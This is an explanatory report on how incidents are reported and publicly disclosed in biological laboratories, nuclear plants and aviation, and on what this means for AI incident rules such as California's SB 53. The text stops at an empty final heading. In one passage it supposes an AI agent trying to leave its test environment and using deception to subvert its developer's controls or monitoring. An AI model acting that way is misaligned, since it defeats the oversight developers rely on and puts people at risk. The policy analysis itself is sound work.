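# Public disclosure of incidents in biological and AI research

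## What it means to report an incident and to disclose one

Biological laboratories and AI companies both have incidents during research. For example, a researcher may prick a finger with a needle that has been in an infected animal, or an AI system under test may access a computer it was not supposed to. Reporting an incident means describing it to an institution, a regulator or another body entitled to an account of it, while disclosing it publicly means making it available to anyone, whether through a website, a journal, a records request or a newspaper.

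In the United States, disclosure rules for the two fields are moving in opposite directions. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed that the institutions it funds post every laboratory incident report on a public website (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). A 2025 California law requires AI companies to report their most serious incidents to a state office but exempts those reports from public-records requests (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation).

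### From the worker to the public

Usually, one person knows about an incident first, often the one who made the mistake. The knowledge can then pass to the institution, a regulator, other operators doing similar work, and the public. It can also stop at any point, or be delayed there for years.

On September 24, 2016, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis injected an antibody into a mouse infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause chronic arthritis. As she withdrew the needle, it pierced both pairs of her gloves and grazed a finger. She saw no blood, washed her hands and told nobody, according to The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022). The letters and emails in The Intercept's *Chikungunya Lab Infection Report to NIH* (2022) give the dates of what followed. Her fever began on September 28.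 She told her supervisor on the 29th or the 30th (the documents give both dates), and the university's biosafety officer emailed NIH on the evening of the 30th. A full report followed on October 13, and NIH replied on October 28 with advice about safer needles and hands-on training. The public did not learn of the infection until six years later, on November 1, 2022, after journalists had obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act.

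Reporting also failed between the institution and the regulator. In 2015 the University of Minnesota admitted to NIH that an employee had failed to report four incidents, one of them from 2013. The Intercept reported that the university learned of this only because a journalist had asked its biosafety committee for information.

Other laboratories may need to know about an incident more than the regulator does. Two microbiologists died in July and December 2000 after catching the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* at work. Investigators then found 14 earlier infections of the same kind that had gone unreported, 8 of them fatal. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, argues that the two deaths might have been prevented if those cases had been widely known. Nobody can verify that, though a warning that cited eight deaths would have been hard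 to ignore. GAO also suggested features for a national reporting system covering all biological laboratories, but it notes that Congress took no action.

An incident can also become public without passing through a regulator. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) lists 21 events from three months of work. The university reported three of them to an outside agency, the city's public health commission. It published the other 18, including a mouse bite, a rash from chinchilla hay and burns from a hotplate, without reporting them to any agency. The University of Texas Medical Branch has also posted summaries of its laboratory incidents for many years, according to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases*.

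### Kinds of incident

Safety specialists do not agree on what to call these events. GAO uses a pyramid with accidents at the top, "incidents" that could have done serious harm but did not in the middle, and hazards at the base. Hazards are faults in equipment, procedure or habit that someone could correct before anything happens. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. This wider usage is more convenient because many reporting rules cover both kinds of event. An incident in this sense is an event that harmed people or property, could have done so, or broke a safety or security barrier.

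An accident is an incident that caused unintended harm. The standard biological example is a laboratory-acquired infection. A near miss caused no harm but would have if one more thing had gone wrong. Near misses are far more common than accidents, and GAO considers them especially useful for learning about causes, since accidents are too rare to show a pattern. Near misses are also much easier to hide, because a colleague's illness or death attracts attention, while a spill cleaned up in time may be known only to the person who cleaned it up.

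A rule violation is a departure from a required procedure or approval, whether or not it has consequences. In early 2020, when masks and respirators were scarce, a laboratory at Tufts University worked on a seasonal flu virus without the proper protective equipment. This was a violation from the first day. The laboratory had a second kind of incident when a student spilled a test tube and potentially exposed five people.

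In a misuse incident, someone deliberately uses, steals or tries to obtain a dangerous material or system to do harm. Intent is often unclear at first. A missing vial may be a counting error or a theft, and the institution has to report it before it knows which. US rules for select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to health or agriculture, address this by using one form for theft, loss and release.

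### The parts of a reporting rule

The trigger in a rule is the condition that makes an incident reportable, and the clock is the time allowed between discovering the incident and reporting it. For example, a worker's exposure to a select agent is a trigger. The institution must notify the authorities immediately and send the completed form within seven days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Occupational Health Program*.

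Whether a laboratory must report an incident often depends on which of four biosafety levels (BSLs) applies. Each level sets the precautions for work with an agent. BSL-1 is for agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. BSL-4, the strictest, is for exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease.

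California's AI law instead applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This computing threshold is meant to identify the most capable systems. Frontier developers must report what the law calls "critical safety incidents".

Reporting is mandatory when a law or funding condition requires it, and voluntary when the worker or company may choose. In its review of the research, GAO found that mandatory systems mostly collect reports of serious events and support enforcement, while voluntary systems collect reports of smaller events to learn from them. Many industries use both. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wants an additional channel for ordinary citizens to report AI incidents, and California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents.

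A de-identified report has had names, places and other identifying details removed. An anonymous report never included the reporter's name, so nobody can contact the reporter to ask what happened. The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name and has to protect it.

De-identification is a matter of degree. On the draft form that accompanies NIH's proposed policy (NIH, 2026), institutions would leave out building names, room numbers and the names of everyone involved except the principal investigator (the scientist responsible for the research), but would include the date, the pathogen and job titles. A stranger could not identify a "graduate student" from those details, but colleagues who work nearby probably could.

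### Two hard cases

Suppose a needle contaminated with a virus pierces a worker's glove but not the skin. This is an incident because a barrier failed, and a near miss because a slightly deeper jab could have infected the worker. Whether the laboratory must report it to NIH immediately depends on the containment level. Under the current rules, as set out by Colorado State University (2022), BSL-2 laboratories must immediately report overt exposures, while BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must also report potential ones. A pierced glove over unbroken skin is not an overt exposure, so a BSL-2 laboratory does not have to report it immediately. A BSL-3 laboratory does, unless someone can rule out that the virus got through.

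Boston University is even more cautious at BSL-4. Its *NEIDL Incident Report Q3 2021* (2021) describes a pinhole that a researcher noticed in a suit glove in July 2021. The university reported the pinhole to the city, although its safety staff traced it to an existing defect in the glove. In May 2025 the university reported a torn suit glove that it had classed as "no exposure".

Such caution makes sense because "stops short of the skin" is a judgment, made by someone who is shaken and wants to leave. The student in St. Louis had two pierced gloves and no visible blood, so she could easily have called her accident a near miss. Nobody could have known for certain until she fell ill, when it was too late for an immediate report. If the duty to report had depended on proof of harm, it would have begun four days late.

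Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, tries to leave its test environment but a network block stops it. Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss covers events that could have caused harm but did not, so whether this attempt counts depends on what would have happened without the block. If the block was the last barrier between the agent and the open internet, and the agent was about to attack something there, the attempt was a near miss. If there were three more barriers behind it, the attempt looks more like a hazard, which is a discovery about the model made before anything went wrong.

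A model's tendency to break out may be a more important discovery than a torn glove, because the glove can be thrown away, but the model may break out again wherever someone runs a copy of it.

California's definition applies different criteria to the same event. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a failed escape does not. The developer would still have to report the attempt if the model used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. The deception apparently does not have to succeed. An agent that tried to escape openly would fall outside the definition, and so would one that used deception in a test designed to elicit it. An agent that used the same deception during an ordinary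 coding test might well fall within the definition.

### What a report is for

Incident reports serve emergency response, learning and accountability. The same incident may call for all three, but each purpose involves different people, who need different information to act.

| Purpose | Who needs the information | How soon | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Doctors, health officials, owners of affected computers, sometimes neighbors | Within hours | Who or what is at risk, from which pathogen or system |
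| Learning | Other operators doing similar work | Within weeks or months | Causes and remedies in technical detail, without names |
| Accountability | Regulators, funders, courts, the public | Once someone has established the facts | The institution's name, any rule it broke, what it did afterward |

In the chikungunya case, emergency responders needed little more than the student's name. The virologist Scott Weaver told The Intercept that people carry the most virus in their blood one to four days after infection. The student was going about her normal life during those days, and a mosquito species that can spread the virus was "very abundant" in southern Missouri that year. If she had spoken up at once, she could have stayed indoors. The risk of an outbreak was small because Americans get few mosquito bites, but a report could have reduced it only in those first days, and NIH received its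 email on the sixth day.

That delay hardly mattered for learning. Another laboratory could have used the advice about needles just as well a month later, and had no use for her name. It did need a frank account of what she had done, and workers are unlikely to give one if they expect punishment. This is the reason for the principle of just culture, under which an organization does not punish honest mistakes that people report but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. But a technical account precise enough to help one operator close a gap may also help an attacker find the same gap elsewhere. This is an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

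Accountability requires that the institution be named and that someone outside it be able to examine the case. Greg Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, read the St. Louis report and NIH's response and saw little enforcement or follow-up. NIH's spokesperson maintained that the agency and the university had "successfully" resolved the matter. Readers can weigh these views against each other only because the documents were made public. Publication serves accountability more directly than it serves emergency response or learning. In an emergency, the public can seldom act on the news, except for people who live close enough to be in danger, and operators can learn from one another through a closed network.

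Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals favor opposite designs. A company that can choose whether to report an incident has a good reason not to if the agency receiving the report can fine it. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, and NIH's draft policy does something similar by adding a confidential channel for near misses to its public incident reports.

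## Triggers and clocks: how nuclear plants report

The US nuclear industry has the kind of two-part reporting system that Wei and Heim recommend. Plants must report a long list of events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them, and the NRC puts most of those reports online. The companies that run the plants also share more candid accounts privately through their own institute. Both parts of the system took shape after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A year later, the NRC required plants to report significant events over a dedicated telephone line, which a duty officer answers at any hour, according to the agency's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*.

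### From one hour to 60 days

Emergencies have the shortest deadline. A plant that declares one must call state or local authorities, then the NRC immediately afterward, and in any case within an hour. This rule, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), also sets deadlines of one, four and eight hours for events that are not emergencies. A second eCFR rule, *Licensee event report system*, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery.

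| Clock | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|
| One hour, by telephone | Declaring an emergency; deliberately departing from the plant's operating limits to protect the public in an emergency |
| Four hours, by telephone | Starting a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor; planning a news release about a safety matter |
| Eight hours, by telephone | Serious damage to a main safety barrier; a fault that could have kept a safety system from working; sending a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital |
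| 60 days, in writing | Completing a required shutdown; running the plant outside its operating limits; one fault that disables two independent backups |

The news-release trigger depends on what the company tells others, regardless of what happened in the reactor. A plant that informs another government agency about a safety or environmental matter must also call the NRC within four hours.

Plants must report a fault that "could have prevented" a safety system from working, so this trigger covers near misses. A plant need not report a single failed part under this trigger if other equipment in the same system could have done the job. But the NRC requires a report when one cause disables two backups meant to be independent, because failing together shows they were less independent than their designers thought.

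The written report must be clear to readers who know reactors but have never seen the plant. It gives the cause, if known, of each equipment failure or human error, the planned repairs, and any earlier events of the same kind at the plant. It also gives the manufacturer and model number of each failed part, so that staff at other plants can check whether they have the same one. The report identifies the plant, but the only person it has to name is a contact who can answer questions.

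The NRC's current overhaul of its regulations has not yet changed these triggers. President Trump ordered the overhaul in May 2025, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists more than two dozen rule changes. As of July 2026, the NRC had last amended the telephone rule in March 2023 and the written-report rule in August 2007. New plants can instead use a licensing framework called Part 53, which the NRC completed in March 2026. Part 53 has its own telephone rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*. A pending proposal could change the older triggers in 2027.

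### What the public sees, and when

The NRC normally posts a notice on its public website by the next business day after a plant calls, according to the NRC staff paper *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The written reports go online later.

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically and diesel generators supplied electricity for cooling. The operators declared an "unusual event", the lowest of four emergency classes, which gave them an hour to call the NRC. On the usual schedule, a short public notice would follow on August 11 and the written report by October 9. The report described the loss of power, the plant's response, and the storm debris that clogged a strainer in the water system that cools the diesel generators. By then the owner had decided against repairing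 the plant for its last few weeks of planned operation, so the detail about the strainer was useful mainly to other plants.

A leak at the Monticello plant in Minnesota shows that a public notice can go almost unnoticed. On November 22, 2022, the owner, Xcel Energy, told state officials that it had found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater under the site. Because it had notified another agency, Xcel had four hours to report to the NRC, which posted the report the next day as a non-emergency event. Most residents didn't learn of the leak until March 16, 2023, when Xcel and the state announced that about 400,000 gallons of contaminated water had escaped. State officials said that they had waited for more information, and that the water had not reached the Mississippi River or threatened drinking water.

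Xcel and the NRC had technically disclosed the leak publicly, since anyone who checked the NRC's website in November could have found it. But it was effectively secret to people living nearby for almost four months. The 60-day rule did not cover the leak because its trigger for releases of radioactive liquid excludes tritium.

### A scale for the public and a duty between states

Notices like Monticello's are also hard to interpret. "Tritium in groundwater" sounds alarming, and a reader who has never worked at a plant cannot tell how serious "actuation of the reactor protection system" is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to give the public a rough idea of severity.

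The scale runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step is meant to represent about a tenfold increase in severity. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers even when nobody was harmed. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated 7.

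A single severity rating is easy to report but can be wrong when people most want it. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on March 12, 2011, then raised it to 5 on March 18 and to 7 on April 12, after most of the radioactive release had happened. The scale is a poor guide to what people should do in an emergency, and it was never meant to replace instructions to shelter or evacuate. It is useful mainly for the many smaller events, where a rating of 1 can reassure readers who don't know how a reactor works.

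The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of April 28, after radiation had set off alarms at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October. Its trigger is an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA.

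The convention sets no deadline in hours, but it requires a notification to give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, along with whatever is known about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry it. A neighboring government can use this information in its emergency response before anyone knows who was at fault. The duty is owed to governments, and the convention does not require anyone to tell the public. A state may also supply some of the information in confidence.

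### The operators' private channel

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit plants and judge how well they are run, and its members exchange detailed accounts of what has gone wrong. The accounts include opinions about management and human error that a company's lawyers would probably remove from a public filing.

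INPO voluntarily gave the NRC copies of some reports, on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the dispute was over what "confidential" means. Under the test that courts had used since 1974, the government could withhold a company's information if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in the future.

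In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC, by seven votes to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must provide, but created an easier one for information they volunteer. The government could withhold volunteered information if the provider would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. INPO's reports met that test.

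The requesters had warned that a regulator and an industry could use this rule to avoid publicity. The NRC could have demanded the reports, but by accepting them as voluntary submissions it kept them from the public. The majority answered that nothing in the act obliges an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. That is a correct reading of the statute, but it doesn't answer the policy objection. The safeguard in the nuclear case is that plants must still file their own event reports with the NRC, however much they tell INPO. The public would receive no reports from an industry that had only the private channel.

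The law has since moved further toward confidentiality. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about stores that accept food stamps, the Supreme Court rejected the requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether that promise is always necessary. The distinction between volunteered and compelled information therefore matters much less than it did in 1992. Event reports remain public because the NRC routinely publishes them, so no plant can claim it expected privacy.

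### The uranium spill at Erwin

Security events have their own reporting rules, and the public learns little about the events. A plant must keep protected details, such as the weak points of its guard force, off open telephone lines. If the event is serious enough, the NRC can order the plant to share even classified information over an open line, and the plant must then record the disclosure in its written follow-up, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulations. Few people would object to secrecy about an attack in progress, but similar secrecy also covered an ordinary industrial accident in Erwin, Tennessee.

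Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. On March 6, 2006, about 35 liters of a solution containing highly enriched uranium leaked during a transfer and spread across the floor. A worker noticed yellow liquid running into a hallway.

The main danger was criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction that can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation. Whether one starts depends on the shape of the liquid as well as the amount. Most neutrons escape from a thin puddle before they can split another uranium atom, but fewer escape from a deep pool. The NRC later concluded that a criticality would have been possible if enough solution had collected in an elevator pit close to the spill. A criticality there would probably have badly injured or killed at least one worker.

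Fuel plants have their own strict reporting triggers. According to FindLaw, they must report an accidental criticality, or the loss of every safeguard against a serious accident, within an hour of discovery. Nobody was hurt in the spill, and the NRC knew about it and investigated, but the information went no further. In August 2004, at the urging of the Navy's reactor program, the NRC had begun to mark its documents about the plant "Official Use Only", an administrative label short of formal classification that kept them off its public website. The agency also withdrew more than 1,700 documents already posted there.

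In February 2007 the NRC issued an order in which the company agreed to improve its safety practices, but it withheld the order too. The public can normally request a hearing on such an order within a few weeks, but people in Erwin could not do so because they did not know the order existed. The news came out that spring, more than a year after the spill, because the NRC has to send Congress an annual report on the most serious events at the facilities it licenses. After two senior members of the House of Representatives protested in July, the agency offered a chance to request a hearing and began to release the withheld papers.

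The NRC could reasonably protect details of naval fuel, but the account it eventually sent to Congress described the leak, the elevator pit and the risk to workers without revealing how to make that fuel. The agency could have published much the same account in March 2006. Its mistake was to apply the label to the whole plant instead of only to the facts an enemy might use. The spill rated a 2 on the international scale, and it had no effects across a border, so the Early Notification Convention did not apply. The spill became public only because of the duty to inform Congress.

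A June 2026 proposal would drop some reporting requirements and lengthen some deadlines for facilities that handle nuclear materials, according to Power Magazine. The NRC planned to complete it in February 2027.

### How low should a trigger be?

Most of what plants report is minor. The NRC reports the most serious events to Congress, in the same series that revealed the Erwin spill, and its 2025 report covered only nine, according to PolicyRisk's *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report*, a summary of a federal notice. Regulators who have to read many harmless reports may pay less attention to a serious one, and plant staff spend time on the telephone that they could spend fixing the fault.

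The NRC has accepted this argument before. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) ended the requirement to report events with "little or no safety significance" and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the agency to abolish all non-emergency telephone reports, as described in Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021).

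The best argument for low triggers is an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open there, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the mistake in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at such low power that it came to no harm. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same error at nearly full power, and about half the core melted. Because of the low trigger, the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer had both known about Davis-Besse, but neither passed the warning on to the operators who needed it. Engineers at the manufacturer had written memos urging clearer instructions for operators, which the company failed to send out in time.

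Since 1979 the NRC has looked for such warnings through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Analysts take the failures described in a written event report as given and calculate the probability that the plant's remaining defenses would also have failed, leading to core damage. If two backups remained, either of which could have prevented damage, and each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, that probability would be 1 in 10,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The storm at Duane Arnold hurt nobody and left the core undamaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below the threshold for a significant precursor. Analysts can make this calculation only if plants report events in which the last defenses held.

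This method uses the written reports, so it does not by itself justify an eight-hour telephone call. NRC staff relied on that distinction in 2024, when they proposed to drop six of the non-emergency telephone triggers, arguing that plant inspectors and the 60-day reports would keep the agency sufficiently informed. The text of the written rule supports them on three of the six, which it also covers: emergency cooling, other safety-system activations and faults that could have disabled a safety function. The public would still learn of those events, about two months later. The other three triggers, which have no direct counterpart in the written rule, are news releases and calls to other agencies, contaminated people sent to a hospital, and major losses of emergency communications. Without them, the public might not learn of events like the leak at Monticello, which was disclosed in November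 2022 only through the trigger for calls to other agencies.

The savings would have been small. NRC staff estimated the net benefit to the agency and the industry at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, or at most about $50,000 for each of the country's 94 reactors at the time. One staff member formally objected that the change contradicted the agency's own principle of openness. Another suggested keeping the three triggers for safety systems but allowing more than eight hours for some of the reports. This is the better answer to the complaint about burden, because much of the burden of a telephone call comes from having to make it at once, and a longer deadline reduces that burden without hiding the event.

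The NRC has now made the question part of a much broader proposal. In September 2026 it announced plans to "update" the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The agency aimed to issue the final rule on March 31, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). Its staff have also recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours at power plants by 38 percent (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The 2024 case for fewer telephone reports assumed that inspectors would notice what the plants no longer had to call in, but they would notice less with fewer hours on site.

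## Protected reporting: how aviation learns from errors

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while descending through cloud toward Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling anyone else's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The warning never left the company, unlike the Davis-Besse warning, which at least reached the nuclear regulator.

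Aviation now has two reporting channels. Accidents and the most serious incidents go at once to an independent investigator, who publishes a report. Errors and less serious near misses go to confidential systems, which pass on the lessons without the names.

### Accidents: a public investigation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires airlines and other operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, by the fastest means available. An accident is an event during a flight, from boarding to leaving the aircraft, that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Operators must also give immediate notice of certain serious incidents, including an in-flight fire, an airliner's landing on a taxiway, and some cases in which the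 crew avoided a collision by obeying the cockpit's collision alarm. They must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but they file one on a serious incident only if the NTSB asks.

Congress has charged the NTSB, an independent agency, with establishing the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents, as NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them.

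Other countries follow a similar pattern because of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The country investigating an accident must send a preliminary report, which it may keep confidential, to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, within 30 days. It must publish the final report, if possible within twelve months, according to an ICAO fact sheet. If it misses that date, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance* by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that these standards are binding and that the sole objective of an investigation under the annex is prevention.

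Publicity does little to discourage people from reporting accidents, because nobody can hide an airliner crash. The error six weeks before the TWA 514 crash did not cause a crash itself, so other airlines could learn of it only if someone chose to tell them.

### Errors: a report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, the FAA soon realized that pilots would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

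Suppose an airline pilot mishears an altitude and descends 500 feet too low. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if the pilot reports the error.

The pilot fills in a form, on paper or online, with an identification strip for a name and contact details. A NASA analyst first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the reporter's name attached. Nobody can therefore make an accident confidential by reporting it to NASA.

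Because the pilot's report involves neither an accident nor a crime, the NASA analyst may call to ask what happened. NASA then stamps the time on the identification strip, which carries the pilot's name, and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. The report was confidential when it arrived, but after that even NASA cannot look up who wrote it. Analysts also delete any other details that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends a de-identified warning to the FAA and others who can act on it.

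The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. It may still learn of the descent from another source, such as radar or a controller, and open a case. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
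- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is proof that the pilot filed a report in time. A pilot may file any number of reports, but the finding of a violation stands, so the pilot can avoid a penalty this way only about once every five years.

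NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. It publishes selected reports in an online database and in a monthly newsletter that is typically read more than 1.5 million times a year. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

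NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Many airlines run a similar program, in which a committee from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, nobody may use it as the basis for discipline. Air traffic controllers have an equivalent program.

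### Europe: a duty to report, with protection

The US system relies on pilots to volunteer their errors, whereas European law requires them to report many. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), aircraft captains, mechanics, controllers and ground crews have 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. A regulator may therefore hear of an event six days after it happened, which is soon enough for learning, though it would be slow for an emergency.

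If the employer finds a safety risk, it has 30 days to send the authority its preliminary analysis and normally three months to send the final one. Employers and governments must also run voluntary reporting systems for events not on the mandatory list.

All the reports go into a central European database. Aviation regulators and accident investigators have full access to it. Airlines, manufacturers, researchers and individual pilots may request data, but they may use the data only for the stated purpose and may not pass them on without consent. Journalists and passengers are not among those entitled to request data. Each country publishes a yearly safety review with totals, trends and the action taken. Governments may also publish anonymized reports but do not have to. Europe demands more reports than the United States but guarantees the public less detail, since anyone can read individual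 accounts in NASA's database.

### Where just culture draws the line

The EU regulation also makes just culture a legal principle. It protects front-line staff for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training".

A pilot who misreads an altimeter deserves protection, but one who knowingly descends too early to save time does not. A mechanic who skips a check because everyone in the hangar skips it is harder to classify. The omission is deliberate, so the FAA's waiver would not apply. European protection does not cover "wilful misconduct", or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The mechanic might keep that protection if the risk was not obvious, though an employer or prosecutor could argue otherwise.

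Above that line, employers may not retaliate against a report's author or anyone it mentions because of what the report contains. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learned of only through a report. But national criminal law takes precedence, and people harmed by an error can still sue. The regulation's preamble adds that someone who intentionally failed to report an event they had a duty to report should lose the protection.

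The line is vague, so where it falls depends on who applies it. Employers must write their own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must designate a body to hear employees' complaints. The US system avoids much of the difficulty because NASA does not have to judge how careless a reporter was. The best-known evidence on whether such protection brings in more reports comes from Denmark's legal reform of 2001.

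### What the number of reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate an error rate from volunteered reports, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported, and several people may report the same event. When NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, it called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. This may be right, but a rise in errors could also have produced the surge.

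The public database contains only some of the reports submitted. Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told InvestigateWest that analysts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent. Funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports grew.

These limits matter little for learning, since one good account can reveal a hidden hazard on an approach. But they make a short list of reports poor evidence that a place is safe.

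### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators then searched existing data for earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives the results.

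| Source | Period | Close encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and members of a data-sharing program |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | FAA and the program |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | FAA and the program |
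| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the program, neither of which routinely analyzed the data |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | FAA and the program, neither of which routinely analyzed the data |

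The 33 reports and the 15,214 encounters are not directly comparable. They cover different periods, and many of the encounters may have been routine, because controllers often let a helicopter pilot keep clear of an airplane by sight. The closest encounters are a better comparison. Radar recorded about 2.2 of those a month, and airline pilots filed about 1.5 voluntary reports of close calls a month. Airline pilots were evidently reporting close calls, although their reports and the radar records may not describe the same events.

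Army pilots in the brigade that flew the helicopter had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident, and the NTSB could not establish why. It recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out.

The airline, PSA, required its pilots to report any collision alarm that told them to climb or descend. The equipment does not give those instructions below 900 feet, where following them could be unsafe, so pilots could choose whether to report close calls at low altitude, where the danger was greatest. The jet was below 900 feet when it collided. The lack of these alarms at low altitude also made the airport look safer than average, with 13.9 alarms per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide.

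### Warnings that nobody acted on

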